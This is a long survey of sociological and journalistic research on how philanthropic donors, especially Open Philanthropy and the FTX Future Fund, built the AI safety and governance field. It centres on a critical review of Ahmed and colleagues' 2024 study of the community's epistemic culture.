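# Social-science and journalistic studies of how philanthropy built the AI safety and governance field

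## The field, its funders and what the studies try to show

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Studies of the field's donors usually use the term more narrowly, for the community concerned above all with catastrophe, including human extinction. AI governance is related work on the rules, institutions and norms that should direct how people develop and use AI. A few rich donors paid for much of the early growth of both. Sociologists, reporters, political opponents of the donors and people in the field have since tried to establish how the donors built up the field and what difference their funding made.

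Researchers and advocates in a separate field, usually called AI ethics, stress harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the abuse of low-paid workers. Some of them believe that extinction scenarios draw money and attention away from their work.

Most of the donors belong to or are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find how money and careers can do the most good. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, write that the movement is little more than 15 years old and that its organisations rank causes by the scale of the problem, how far extra effort could solve it, and how little others already do about it. The last test, neglectedness, pushes donors towards subjects that other funders have left alone.

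Many effective altruists also hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. This gives them a reason to care about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because either outcome would affect all later generations. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* summarises the argument that AI could pose such a risk. A machine much cleverer than people might gain a decisive advantage over them, and if its behaviour did not fit human well-being, it could threaten the species even without consciousness or ill will.

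Field-building is spending on people, organisations, training, prizes and venues to turn a subject into an established field. The same donor may pay for a summer school, a student's first stipend and the institute that hires the student three years later. Critics often class this as philanthrocapitalism, a term sociologists use for wealthy donors modelling their giving on investment and applying business methods to public problems.

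### The donors and their money

The largest donor by far is a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). One of its early AI grants was $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute, which was then running a competition for research on safe AI. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates the grant to August 2015. Open Philanthropy gave less than Elon Musk, who had given the institute $10 million, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

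In 2016 Open Philanthropy increased its commitment to AI risk and published a plan to build the field, most of which did not yet exist. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would get more senior staff time that year than any other cause. He saw only a few groups working on such risks. Most of them had ties to effective altruism, and few of their people had much experience of mainstream machine learning. Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to take up the problem and more institutions with policy expertise to join them.

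The field had a second big funder for a little over eight months in 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in late February and by the end of June had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. AI accounted for 76 of these but only $20 million, less than the $34 million that went to effective altruism itself. The fund gave more than 100 outsiders their own grantmaking budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their recommendations within 72 hours. Some of this money went to more than twenty university students, who each got between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety.

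Then FTX failed, and the fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In announcing the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that from 2015 it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its spending on technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and likely more than $1 billion in 2026, of which $352 million was committed in August.

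Outside estimates differ slightly because the total depends on which grants count as AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, puts Coefficient's 2025 total at $400 million, counting public grants from two of its funds. The figures below for the five largest funders also come from the *Bulletin*, and several are guesses based on public statements.

| Funder | Source of the money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
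|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Various donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35M | $30M |

By these figures, Coefficient gave more than twice as much in 2025 as all the other funders on the list combined. If the guesses for 2026 are right, its giving will more than double, but its share of the total will fall from about 70% to a little over half.

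Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution best shows the new scale. Resolution, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Of the grant, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* adds that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and that Coefficient is for now the only funder. The grant is Coefficient's largest for AI safety. Its largest overall was for malaria nets in August 2026, to which Coefficient gave $212 million, according to Coefficient Giving (2026).

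More money may come from a new source, the fortunes made at AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, though many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said AI fortunes could yield around $40 billion a year for all causes in an interview with Smith (2026), published as *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Nobody knows how much of that would go to AI safety, but money made from AI companies would then pay for much of the outside scrutiny of those companies. Stan (2026) pointed out this dependence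 before the listing, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Some overlap already existed, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally.

### Two terms from the study of science

Academic work on the field uses two similar-sounding concepts. One is epistemic culture, the set of practices by which a community makes knowledge and decides what counts as knowing. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in collaborations of hundreds and spent much of their effort studying their own detector, including its errors and background noise, before they trusted a result. The biologists worked mostly alone at the bench, and when a procedure failed they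 tended to vary it until something worked, without finding out why the first version had failed. Both groups did good science but had different ideas of what it takes to know something. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied the concept to AI safety in a 2024 study.

An epistemic community is a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, and whose advice reaches decision-makers. The political scientist Peter Haas popularized the term around 1990, partly through research on pollution in the Mediterranean. Marine scientists and ecologists there agreed on what was harming the sea and what governments should do, and some gained posts in their national administrations. Haas found that support for pollution control was stronger in countries where these experts had become established inside government.

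A group can have an epistemic culture without influencing anyone. So an observer who spends a year at AI safety workshops may learn a lot about how the participants argue, but not whether any minister listened to them.

### Foundations that built fields before

Donors have built fields many times before, and other scholars have studied the results. Writers on AI philanthropy cite Tim Bartley's 2007 study of forest certification, the labelling of timber from well-managed forests. Bartley found that a group of American foundations had coordinated their grants to create a field of organisations around certification. The foundations' power lay in deciding what kind of project environmental groups could join, and their money drew a wide range of these groups into a market-based programme. The money did not simply make the groups less confrontational, since protests against retailers continued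 and gave those companies a reason to buy certified wood.

Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) is about American law. Philanthropy Daily attributes the movement's success to its founders' ideas and to steady support from donors, who backed professors of law and economics, public-interest law firms and the Federalist Society, a debating club and professional network. Teles used interviews and the organisations' internal papers to show that donors, disappointed by the early law firms, moved money towards universities and networks. Some veterans of conservative legal groups later joined the Reagan administration. According to HistPhil's *History of Philanthropy and Conservatism* (2018), they argued there with more traditional Republican lawyers over property rights and regulation, and a more libertarian policy agenda gradually took shape.

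Open Philanthropy knew this literature. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) reviewed for the organisation how donors had grown young fields, using cases chosen partly for their similarity to the new field of AI risk. Muehlhauser, who still recommends AI grants there, concluded that the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres) often work. The fullest case is bioethics, where the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations helped to start the first two major institutes around 1970. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84% did.

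Yet Muehlhauser thought money was only part of the cause. Doctors' organisations had declined to speak with authority on medical ethics, scandals and heart transplants had made the subject pressing, and in his view the funders "got lucky". The same caution applies to the law case. According to the forum post *Estimates on expected effects of movement pressure group*, people in effective altruist grantmaking often cite Teles's book as an "existence proof" that philanthropy can have very large long-run effects. The post was written to find out how often such efforts succeed, which a famous success cannot show.

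### Four claims, and one invented grant

Studies of AI philanthropy make or imply four claims. The description claim is that donors paid for the field's people, organisations and venues. The access claim is that people funded this way reached positions near decision-makers. The influence claim is that the funding changed research or policy. The narrowing claim is that the funding crowded out questions that would otherwise have been studied.

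Suppose a donor gives $2 million to an imaginary Alder Institute, which hires five researchers to study whether AI models could help someone build a biological weapon. Two years later, one of them takes a job with a senator. The senator introduces a bill that would make companies test their models for this danger before release.

Grant records and payrolls can settle the descriptive claim, and in this case they would do so quickly. A stronger claim is that the institute would not exist without the donor, and testing it requires knowing who else might have funded the institute. Berger told Smith that the infrastructure of groups like Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in saying so, but for many such groups no other funder is easy to name. Donors have their own reasons to count people and groups. In *Potential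 risks from advanced AI*, an effective altruist talk, Dewey conceded that growing the field might be the wrong strategy, but valued it partly because growth can be measured.

Proving the access claim requires staff lists, meeting records or the names of witnesses at hearings, and a link from those names to the money. The researcher's new job would count as evidence, as would a place on the Horizon fellowship, which Open Philanthropy funded and which put technology advisers into congressional offices. The Alder payroll could not have proved the claim, because the other four researchers may never have met a politician. Donors may intend this access and discuss it openly. Berger also remarked that the experts philanthropy trains now are the kind of people regulators could later hire.

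None of this shows that the researcher changed the bill. Perhaps the senator had promised such tests in a speech a year earlier and hired someone who already agreed. To establish influence, an investigator would want drafts from before and after the researcher arrived, accounts from colleagues with no stake in the story, or a comparison with similar offices that had no such adviser. Haas had something like that comparison in the Mediterranean. For influence on research, one could compare what people worked on after winning a grant with what others worked on after narrowly missing one. One could also study researchers who lost money when the FTX Future Fund failed, since they lost it for reasons unrelated to their work.

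Narrowing is even harder to prove, because a study has to show that research is missing. Suppose that when the Alder Institute opened, the only people working on AI harms were ten researchers studying errors in the software that decides welfare claims. If the institute's five researchers are all newcomers, the welfare group's share of the field falls from all of it to two-thirds, though no question has gone unstudied. If three of the five left the welfare group for better pay and nobody replaced them, seven remain, and the grant has crowded out some of their work. A chart of shares would show a decline in both cases. To distinguish them, a study has to trace the careers of the people involved or find out what happened to the posts and budgets they left. Narrowing also does not depend on the senator, and could happen in full even if the bill died in committee.

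A donor's stated preferences are a small part of the evidence here. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was tentatively less likely to focus on job losses and inequality from automation than on misuse and accidents, because the economic harms would probably come on gradually, would be less extreme, and were somewhat less neglected. This documents one funder's choice about what to pay for. If he was right that the economic harms were less neglected, other people were already studying them with other funding, and the narrowing claim then depends on whether they stopped.

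## Ahmed and colleagues' 2024 study of the AI safety community

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, all at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, began studying how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge. Ahmed had just finished a doctorate on China's social credit system, a government blacklisting scheme. Their article, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in the online journal First Monday in 2024. It examines how the community develops and sustains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices.

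The article opens with an imagined computer science student at an American university who wants to think about the ethics of the work. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines that outthink people, and follows online debates about how AI will shape humanity's future. The student then takes a job building language models at a tech company and spends spare time reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually the student notices that the community behind these choices is also shaping how companies, universities, journalists and policymakers think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues write that real careers follow roughly this path. The story doesn't mention donors, though in reality a donor might well have paid for the campus group and some of the papers.

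Ahmed and colleagues' main claim is that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk, who used to belong to overlapping circles, have merged into one coherent epistemic community. Their definition of such a community requires clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Unlike Haas's, it does not require that decision-makers listen to the community, though they think officials do. They argue that members now work throughout the tech industry, academia and policy organisations, and that this guarantees the community a continuing say in debates about AI.

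### How the team worked

In a podcast discussion that Hendrix (2024) published as *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled meeting members of the AI safety community at academic and industry events throughout graduate school at Berkeley. They seemed tightly knit and well placed, but a little outside the mainstream. The project began when Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund and the team wondered what a sudden supply of money would do for such a group. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on a philosophy podcast, Ahmed said they started with the fund to find out who did AI safety work. They also looked early on at 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist movement's main career-advice site.

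Studies of philanthropy that start from a funder are likely to find that the money and the community are linked, because everyone on a funder's grant list has attracted a donor. A researcher who worried about the same risks on an ordinary university salary would be harder to find this way.

The article's history goes back to the early 2000s, but it was prompted by events in 2022 and 2023, when FTX's Future Fund opened and failed and talk of extinction became regular news. Ahmed remembered asking the co-authors why the work would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. They answered that it would still show how a wave of AI hype gets people to accept beliefs without much criticism and build careers around them. The community grew instead. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described also coming to the subject through the story of an AI arms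 race between the United States and China, which was becoming one about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks. The two accounts are compatible, since the FTX money explains the timing and the arms race explains why a China specialist was interested.

"Qualitative study of a community's practices" is a safer label for the study than "ethnography", which later writers have used. An ethnography usually means that a researcher spent months among the people concerned and wrote from field notes. Ahmed and colleagues do not use the word in their abstract or introduction. They describe analyzing four "core sites" in the community's culture, aim for a rich description, and call the result an initial landscape for others to build on. The sites are career pages and forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, all of which a researcher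 can study without joining a laboratory or an institute. UCLA DataX does call Ahmed "a careful ethnographer", as a description of the scholar rather than of this study. Ahmed has also done newer fieldwork on how American AI engineers imagine utopia and dystopia, according to Luma's notice for the talk *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*.

The same team had a second project that was closer to fieldwork. A seminar notice, Princeton SPIA's *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, lists it as a collaboration in progress on the working practices of people in alignment, alongside another on the community's epistemic culture. Ahmed told Overthink that the team asked people what it means to work on alignment, what they do every day, and how they know they are making progress. Ahmed said little about the answers, so the interviews add some impressions of the people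 but hardly any evidence about their methods.

### The four sites

80,000 Hours gives career advice to this community, and its job board sorts vacancies by the cause they serve. Ahmed said its AI listings had spread from OpenAI and Anthropic to Microsoft and the British government. When the research began, the site's advisers were telling readers that existential risk was the neglected problem because everybody was working on AI ethics instead. Ahmed thinks the reverse is now true because so much money has gone into existential risk.

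Ahmed and colleagues treat career advice and web forums as a single site because the two support each other. People follow the advice towards jobs and find company and things to read on the forums, and some of those who get the jobs post research for newcomers. Ahmed had the impression that many people mainly wanted somewhere to discuss these ideas without stigma. Donors pay for much of what surrounds the advice, including fellowships and boot camps that can lead a student to a well-paid job at an AI company. According to Ahmed, the team's work partly inspired a later Washington Post report on this route.

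People inside the movement had seen a risk in this. A conversation with the founder of an AI safety career service at a Boston conference in 2022 prompted the forum post *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA*. The post concedes that steering people into useful jobs without giving them the reasoning behind the choice probably works in the short run, but warns that a movement full of such recruits will reason worse in the end. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, drafted in December 2022, describes newcomers who leave confused but believe the conclusions anyway, though it allows that someone might do useful technical work without a personal theory of why AI is dangerous. Both posts support the team's picture of a community that worries a good deal about recruitment, and they show that some of its members could see how recruitment might distort belief.

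Forecasters put a probability on a statement, such as that AGI will exist by 2043, and revise the number as evidence comes in. Ahmed asked what it could mean to produce knowledge about something so speculative. For short-range forecasts there is a reasonable answer, because forecasters can check their accuracy, much as Knorr Cetina's physicists check their detector. If they gave 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy should have happened. The check is much weaker for a claim about human extinction. Good scores on elections and inflation may show that a person reasons carefully, but nobody can yet score that person's forecasts for 2100.

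Donors have paid for such forecasts directly. The FTX Future Fund held a contest on three propositions: that AGI will arrive by 2043, that it will arrive by 2100, and that, if it arrives by 2070, people will lose control of it and go extinct or drastically curtail their future. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, a post written for the contest, sets out these propositions and questions whether more AI forecasting is worth the effort.

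Research papers are the third site. Ahmed told Overthink that people post research on web forums without peer review, and that a shared sense of urgency leads others to build on it very quickly. Ahmed and colleagues want to know how a community turns its moral claims into technical solutions and policy advice in this way. If a group already agrees that loss of control is the most important danger, researchers can publish a paper on controlling a model without arguing that the work is important, and the readers most likely to respond will not ask them to.

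Insiders have also made this criticism. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom* points out that almost every academic discipline has adopted peer review, that governments rely on it where they can, and that comments and upvotes on the community's forums are no substitute. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's faults by building their own intellectual system, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths. Yet machine learning in general relies heavily on unreviewed preprints. A stricter test would be to follow particular claims through the safety forums and through ordinary journals, to see whether errors last longer on the forums.

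Ahmed was most interested in the grants that went to people outside the AI safety community. Some computer science professors used Future Fund money to buy out a semester of teaching so that they could do research. Ahmed told Hendrix that they saw it as a grant like any other and did not look into the project behind the money. Ahmed also credits the community with helping to start a $20 million pool of grants at the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science. Those grants bring AI safety into ordinary university channels.

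A course buyout is one of the few cases in this material where someone could test whether funding influenced research, by comparing a professor's papers before and after the semester without teaching. Without that comparison, it's possible that the professor was already writing the same kind of paper and only finished it sooner. The grant may have displaced a lecture course rather than other research.

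Donors' influence is easiest to see in prize competitions, because the donor chooses the question and the reward. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead gave entrants three months and offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. Entries could also win by informing a panel of "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, whom the company Good Judgment selected.

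The top prize was for work that substantially changed the fund's own probabilities. A critic could therefore have won a large sum by persuading the fund that it was far too worried, which suggests that it wanted more than agreement. But the fund also set the questions. An entrant could argue that the chance of catastrophe was tiny, but had no obvious way to argue that police use of face recognition deserved the money more. Prizes like this can widen the range of answers to a question while also making the question more important.

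The prizes were probably never paid. After FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead wrote, in a personal capacity, that payment seemed very unlikely and suggested that entrants save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy would hold in 2023. Open Philanthropy held it and gave at least one award of $75,000. The competition survived because another donor with similar concerns took it up, which makes it harder to measure what a single donor added, since Open Philanthropy might have funded part of the Future Fund's work anyway.

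### Who the people were

Ahmed criticizes the field severely but speaks fairly warmly of many people in it. She told Overthink that most of the interviewees were "very earnest" and that some were neither effective altruists nor longtermists. In 2019, while doing fieldwork in China, she met people from the San Francisco Bay Area who wore effective altruist merchandise but said that they did not really identify with the movement and just liked the community. Most came from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, and some were philosophers. They had often read the same few books by Bostrom and the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

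Ahmed describes the community in 2022 as still fairly small but very well funded by philanthropies and individual tech billionaires. Yet a lot of its labour was voluntary. Grants can explain how an institute pays its staff, but they explain less about why someone writes forum posts at night for nothing. That person may be hoping for a grant or a job, or may simply believe that the problem is urgent. Ahmed thinks volunteers are also motivated by a heroic story in which history remembers them as the people who brought about utopia.

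When Ahmed's team presented the research at Princeton, Molly Crockett, an audience member, compared it with research funded by the tobacco industry and asked whether this community habitually declared its funding. Ahmed told Hendrix that it tended to do nearly the opposite, because some people on the forums had advised others to omit or play down a project's connection to effective altruism. This is better evidence than a general suspicion of secrecy, though Ahmed did not say how many such posts the team had found. It also helps to explain the professors with course buyouts. If some grantees do not know what their funder hopes for, and others know but keep quiet about it, readers of the resulting papers cannot easily judge the funder's influence on them.

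Ahmed and Jaźwińska have more recently studied the press. Ahmed told UCLA DataX that philanthropies pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, some of whom may already share the funders' view of AI, and that in recent years about a fifth of *Time* magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI came from AI safety. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* documents the fellowships, and the Tarbell Center, which runs one, defends its fellows' journalism. The *Time* figure is harder to interpret, because a fifth might be far too high for a small research field or about right for a list of people its compilers consider influential. According to Ahmed, Jaźwińska increasingly thinks the list misrepresents expert opinion.

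### One community or several

The article's boldest claim is that these circles form "one coherent" community. Its definition of a community requires shared values, and Ahmed's own remarks make the claim hard to accept without qualification. Ahmed has described supporters who reject many of the ideas, professors who did not know what their funder believed, and a community "very divided" over regulation. Some members work for AI companies and others want the companies to stop, though both may have read the same books and used the same forums. Ahmed noted that the group that wants the companies to stop is not particularly well funded.

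Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a boundary object, a term from the sociology of science for something that several groups can work on together although each understands it differently. Groups that share the term can therefore cooperate without forming one community. For example, people worried about extinction, civil rights advocates and national security officials could all support President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI because each found their own idea of safety in it.

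Ahmed and colleagues are still partly right about the merger. Even if its members disagreed, it was unusual for a single network to offer a person friends, reading, a career, an outlet for research and a source of money. The evidence fits a dense core with a wide, uneven margin better than a single coherent group. Where the boundary is drawn affects the rest of the argument. The community reaches into dozens of university departments if every professor with one Future Fund grant counts as a member, but it looks less influential if membership requires the shared values in the definition, because many of those professors would no longer count.

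Ahmed and colleagues chose not to compare the AI safety community with others, though a comparison would help. They mention the AI ethics community, which they note is often portrayed as the direct opponent of AI safety, but explain that they will not study parallel communities in depth because they want to describe this one richly. That limit is reasonable for a single article, but it means readers cannot tell from the study which of these practices are specific to AI safety and which are common to any field in its early years. Bioethics grew through donors' institutes in the 1970s, and young fields generally hold workshops, offer prizes and find jobs for their students.

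Ahmed partly accepts the point. Ahmed told Overthink that the community has not distorted the institutions it uses, because philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations exist to be used in this way. Ahmed is troubled by how quickly institutions fell for the hype. Students were asking for alignment courses and forming campus groups, and tech companies had redirected staff to language models. That shifts the criticism to the institutions. If a few hundred million dollars can sway them so easily, another rich group could later sway them in a different direction.

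The study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society. Burrell told Hendrix that she belongs to what one might call the AI ethics community. She knew of several papers about power in AI that had failed to find a publisher, asked around for more, and found a journal willing to publish them together. The contributors then reviewed one another's work. A close-knit group with a shared moral concern had found the established venues unwelcoming and made its own. Ahmed and colleagues describe something similar in AI safety, though with much more money behind it.

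### What the setting does to the findings

In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. The issue's other articles cover subjects that include robot rights, content moderation and undersea cables in Africa. The best known is Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's essay on the ideologies behind AGI, which is listed beside Ahmed and colleagues' study in dblp's *First Monday, Volume 29*.

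The editors wanted a "supportive" review process because earlier reviewers had objected to some of the papers. In Metcalf's summary, reviewers had told authors not to name power, or had complained that a paper was too negative about a community or generalised too much about people. He thought the papers were sound empirical work and that the objections reflected pressure within computing against criticism of the community. He may be right about the pressure, but over-generalising about people is the fault a sceptic would look for in a claim that several overlapping communities have become one. Metcalf did not say which papers had received which complaints, so reviewers may not have made this objection to Ahmed and colleagues' paper. Even so, a process designed to protect authors from the objection was a poor way to find out whether it applied to them.

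The notes to the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe a field sustained by a sense of urgency that it keeps reproducing. Ahmed told Hendrix that this urgency may lead policymakers to spend their limited time on speculative dangers while problems with tested remedies wait. On Overthink she went much further and compared the way AI safety was built to the way race science was, since proponents of race science also created journals and venues to make a contested subject respectable. The comparison is weak because founders of good sciences create journals too.

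None of this makes the observations false. Anyone can look at a job board or read the rules of a competition, and a scholar's hostility doesn't make an accurate report of them less useful. Ahmed and colleagues' stance matters more when they characterise what they saw. They write that the community's culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims", and imply that outsiders need to understand this before trusting the claims. The same sentence could describe the contributors to the special issue, or epidemiologists who chose their field to save lives. To make it a criticism specific to AI safety, someone would have to show that members' convictions led them to accept weaker evidence than a comparison group did.

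Ahmed dislikes the contest between the AI ethics and AI safety camps and has said that treating the two as opposites never made sense to her. She also acknowledged to Overthink that things could "get really weird really soon", in a friend's words, and said she would not discard everything the safety community works on. She gave watermarks that identify machine-written text as an example of a useful, limited fix.

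### Whether a community can define the field

Ahmed and colleagues treat AI safety as the community that goes by that name. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue instead for what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under this definition, a study of racial bias in hiring software is AI safety research even if its author is unfamiliar with longtermism.

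The two philosophers think that many AI safety researchers would probably agree with the definition if asked, but that people in the field often speak and act in ways that conflict with it. They distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that guides how they sort cases. Influential texts define AI safety broadly, as work against unintended and harmful behaviour in AI systems. In practice, researchers and organisations tend to use the name only for work on future catastrophes, or treat the subject as a branch of safety engineering, and to treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Such labels affect what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom officials call on as experts.

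Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broader concept partly because they think it explains the work better. Testers use similar methods to find out whether a language model will produce hate speech and whether it will explain how to make a dangerous chemical, so a boundary between the two looks arbitrary. They also give a practical reason. If the purpose is to reduce harm, people should judge each project by how much harm it could prevent, and they will do that badly if half the projects are in another field. The philosophers conclude that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms should work together more, and that both should take part when politicians discuss AI safety.

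The Safety Conception settles who belongs to the field but not how to divide the money, so anyone who believes that existential risk is far graver than other AI harms could accept it and still spend every dollar on preventing catastrophe. The philosophers also still rely on the idea of a community, since they use "field" for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who study a subject. That fits the community Ahmed and colleagues studied rather better than it fits the whole range of work on AI harms, where many researchers barely read each other's work. Their title asks what we want AI safety to be, and the broad field they describe is largely a proposal.

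Whether philanthropy could have narrowed AI safety, as some critics say, depends on how the field is defined. If AI safety means the community that donors built around existential risk, which is the community Ahmed and colleagues studied, donors can hardly have narrowed it, because it was narrow from the beginning. The critics need a broader definition that includes all research meant to reduce AI's harms. Under that definition, donors who fund only one kind of work change the make-up of the field, and researchers can ask whether the other kinds lost people or money.

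The study is strongest as a description of how career advice, forums, forecasts, papers and prizes hold a community together. It gives examples of donors paying for some of these, but does not trace the money through the field as a whole. It also shows a plausible route to political access, since members took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, but a job at a policy organisation does not necessarily bring access to ministers. The claim that members' ideas changed policy needs evidence from inside government, which the study's design could not supply.

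A month after the study was published, Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took the section headed "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" in a bipartisan Senate plan as a sign of the community's political influence. The community may have been responsible for that section, but the senators might equally have written it after a year of newspaper stories about ChatGPT. We can't tell which from the text alone.

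### How others cite the study

The study's first readers included some of its subjects. Someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, where a commenter complained about the long paragraphs and could not find the main takeaway. Critics of the field have drawn conclusions from the study more readily, and a few go beyond its claims.

Metcalf, one of the editors, told Hendrix that the article shows "a very deliberate effort to change the course of science", in which money draws scientists and policy specialists into one ideology and obscures other paths. He added that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much oxygen that takes up. His claim that this money narrows the field goes well beyond the study, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the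 parallel communities that would have lost out. Ahmed said something similar in the same conversation, that better disclosure would reveal how some voices are "crowding out others". That is a fair hypothesis, but a list of funders would show who paid for the more prominent voices, not which others were crowded out.

Wang cites the study when describing a culture that "drives much of today's research and policymaking". Ahmed and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the community is gaining influence and that policymakers have turned to it. Wang also uses the study chiefly as a history of ideas and leaves out its most distinctive material, on job boards, prizes and grants.

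*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the study as an ethnography and a diagnosis of the field. It cites the study as finding heavy reliance on trust and reputation, outsized policy influence for a small group, and the risk of an epistemic monoculture, in which everyone produces knowledge in the same way and so misses the same errors. It then recommends a code of conduct for researchers, with public sharing of research materials and open checks on results, so that outsiders can challenge a close-knit group's claims. These measures might do some good whatever the study found. But the word "monoculture" appears in neither the study's abstract nor its introduction, and a risk of monoculture is a much weaker finding than an observed one.

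The oddest citations of the study are in *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), an analysis of 75 safety documents from three AI companies. De and colleagues summarise the study well in one place, as an account of how academic institutions, funding, student groups and competitions build up a field. Elsewhere they cite it when discussing AI safety researchers' "deference to corporate interests", although Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's practices rather than corporate power, which was De and colleagues' own subject. They also credit it with arguing that institutions attach people to certain norms and futures through feelings of comfort and reassurance. That argument has little to do with the forecasts and job boards that the study discusses. It sounds much more like the work of Sara Ahmed, a feminist theorist who writes about emotion and institutions, and De and colleagues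 may have confused the two Ahmeds.

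## Interview and document studies of effective altruism as philanthropy

Ahmed and colleagues described the AI safety community without comparing it with any other. Taillandier and colleagues make part of that comparison by studying AI safety alongside two other causes that effective altruists fund, neglected tropical diseases and cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells). They ask how people in the movement come to believe that a cause deserves money, and what happens when these donors meet the experts who already work on it.

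The paper combines three studies that the researchers had done separately. Vanderslott interviewed 55 scientists, officials and charity workers between 2013 and 2017 about the politics of tropical diseases. Stephens studied cultured meat from 2010 to 2023 through 76 interviews and some direct observation. The third study, a history of transhumanism (the movement to improve human bodies and minds through technology), drew on 46 interviews around San Francisco and in Oxford, Cambridge and London. During a four-year collaboration, the researchers added 5 interviews on tropical diseases, 20 on cultured meat and 15 on AI safety.

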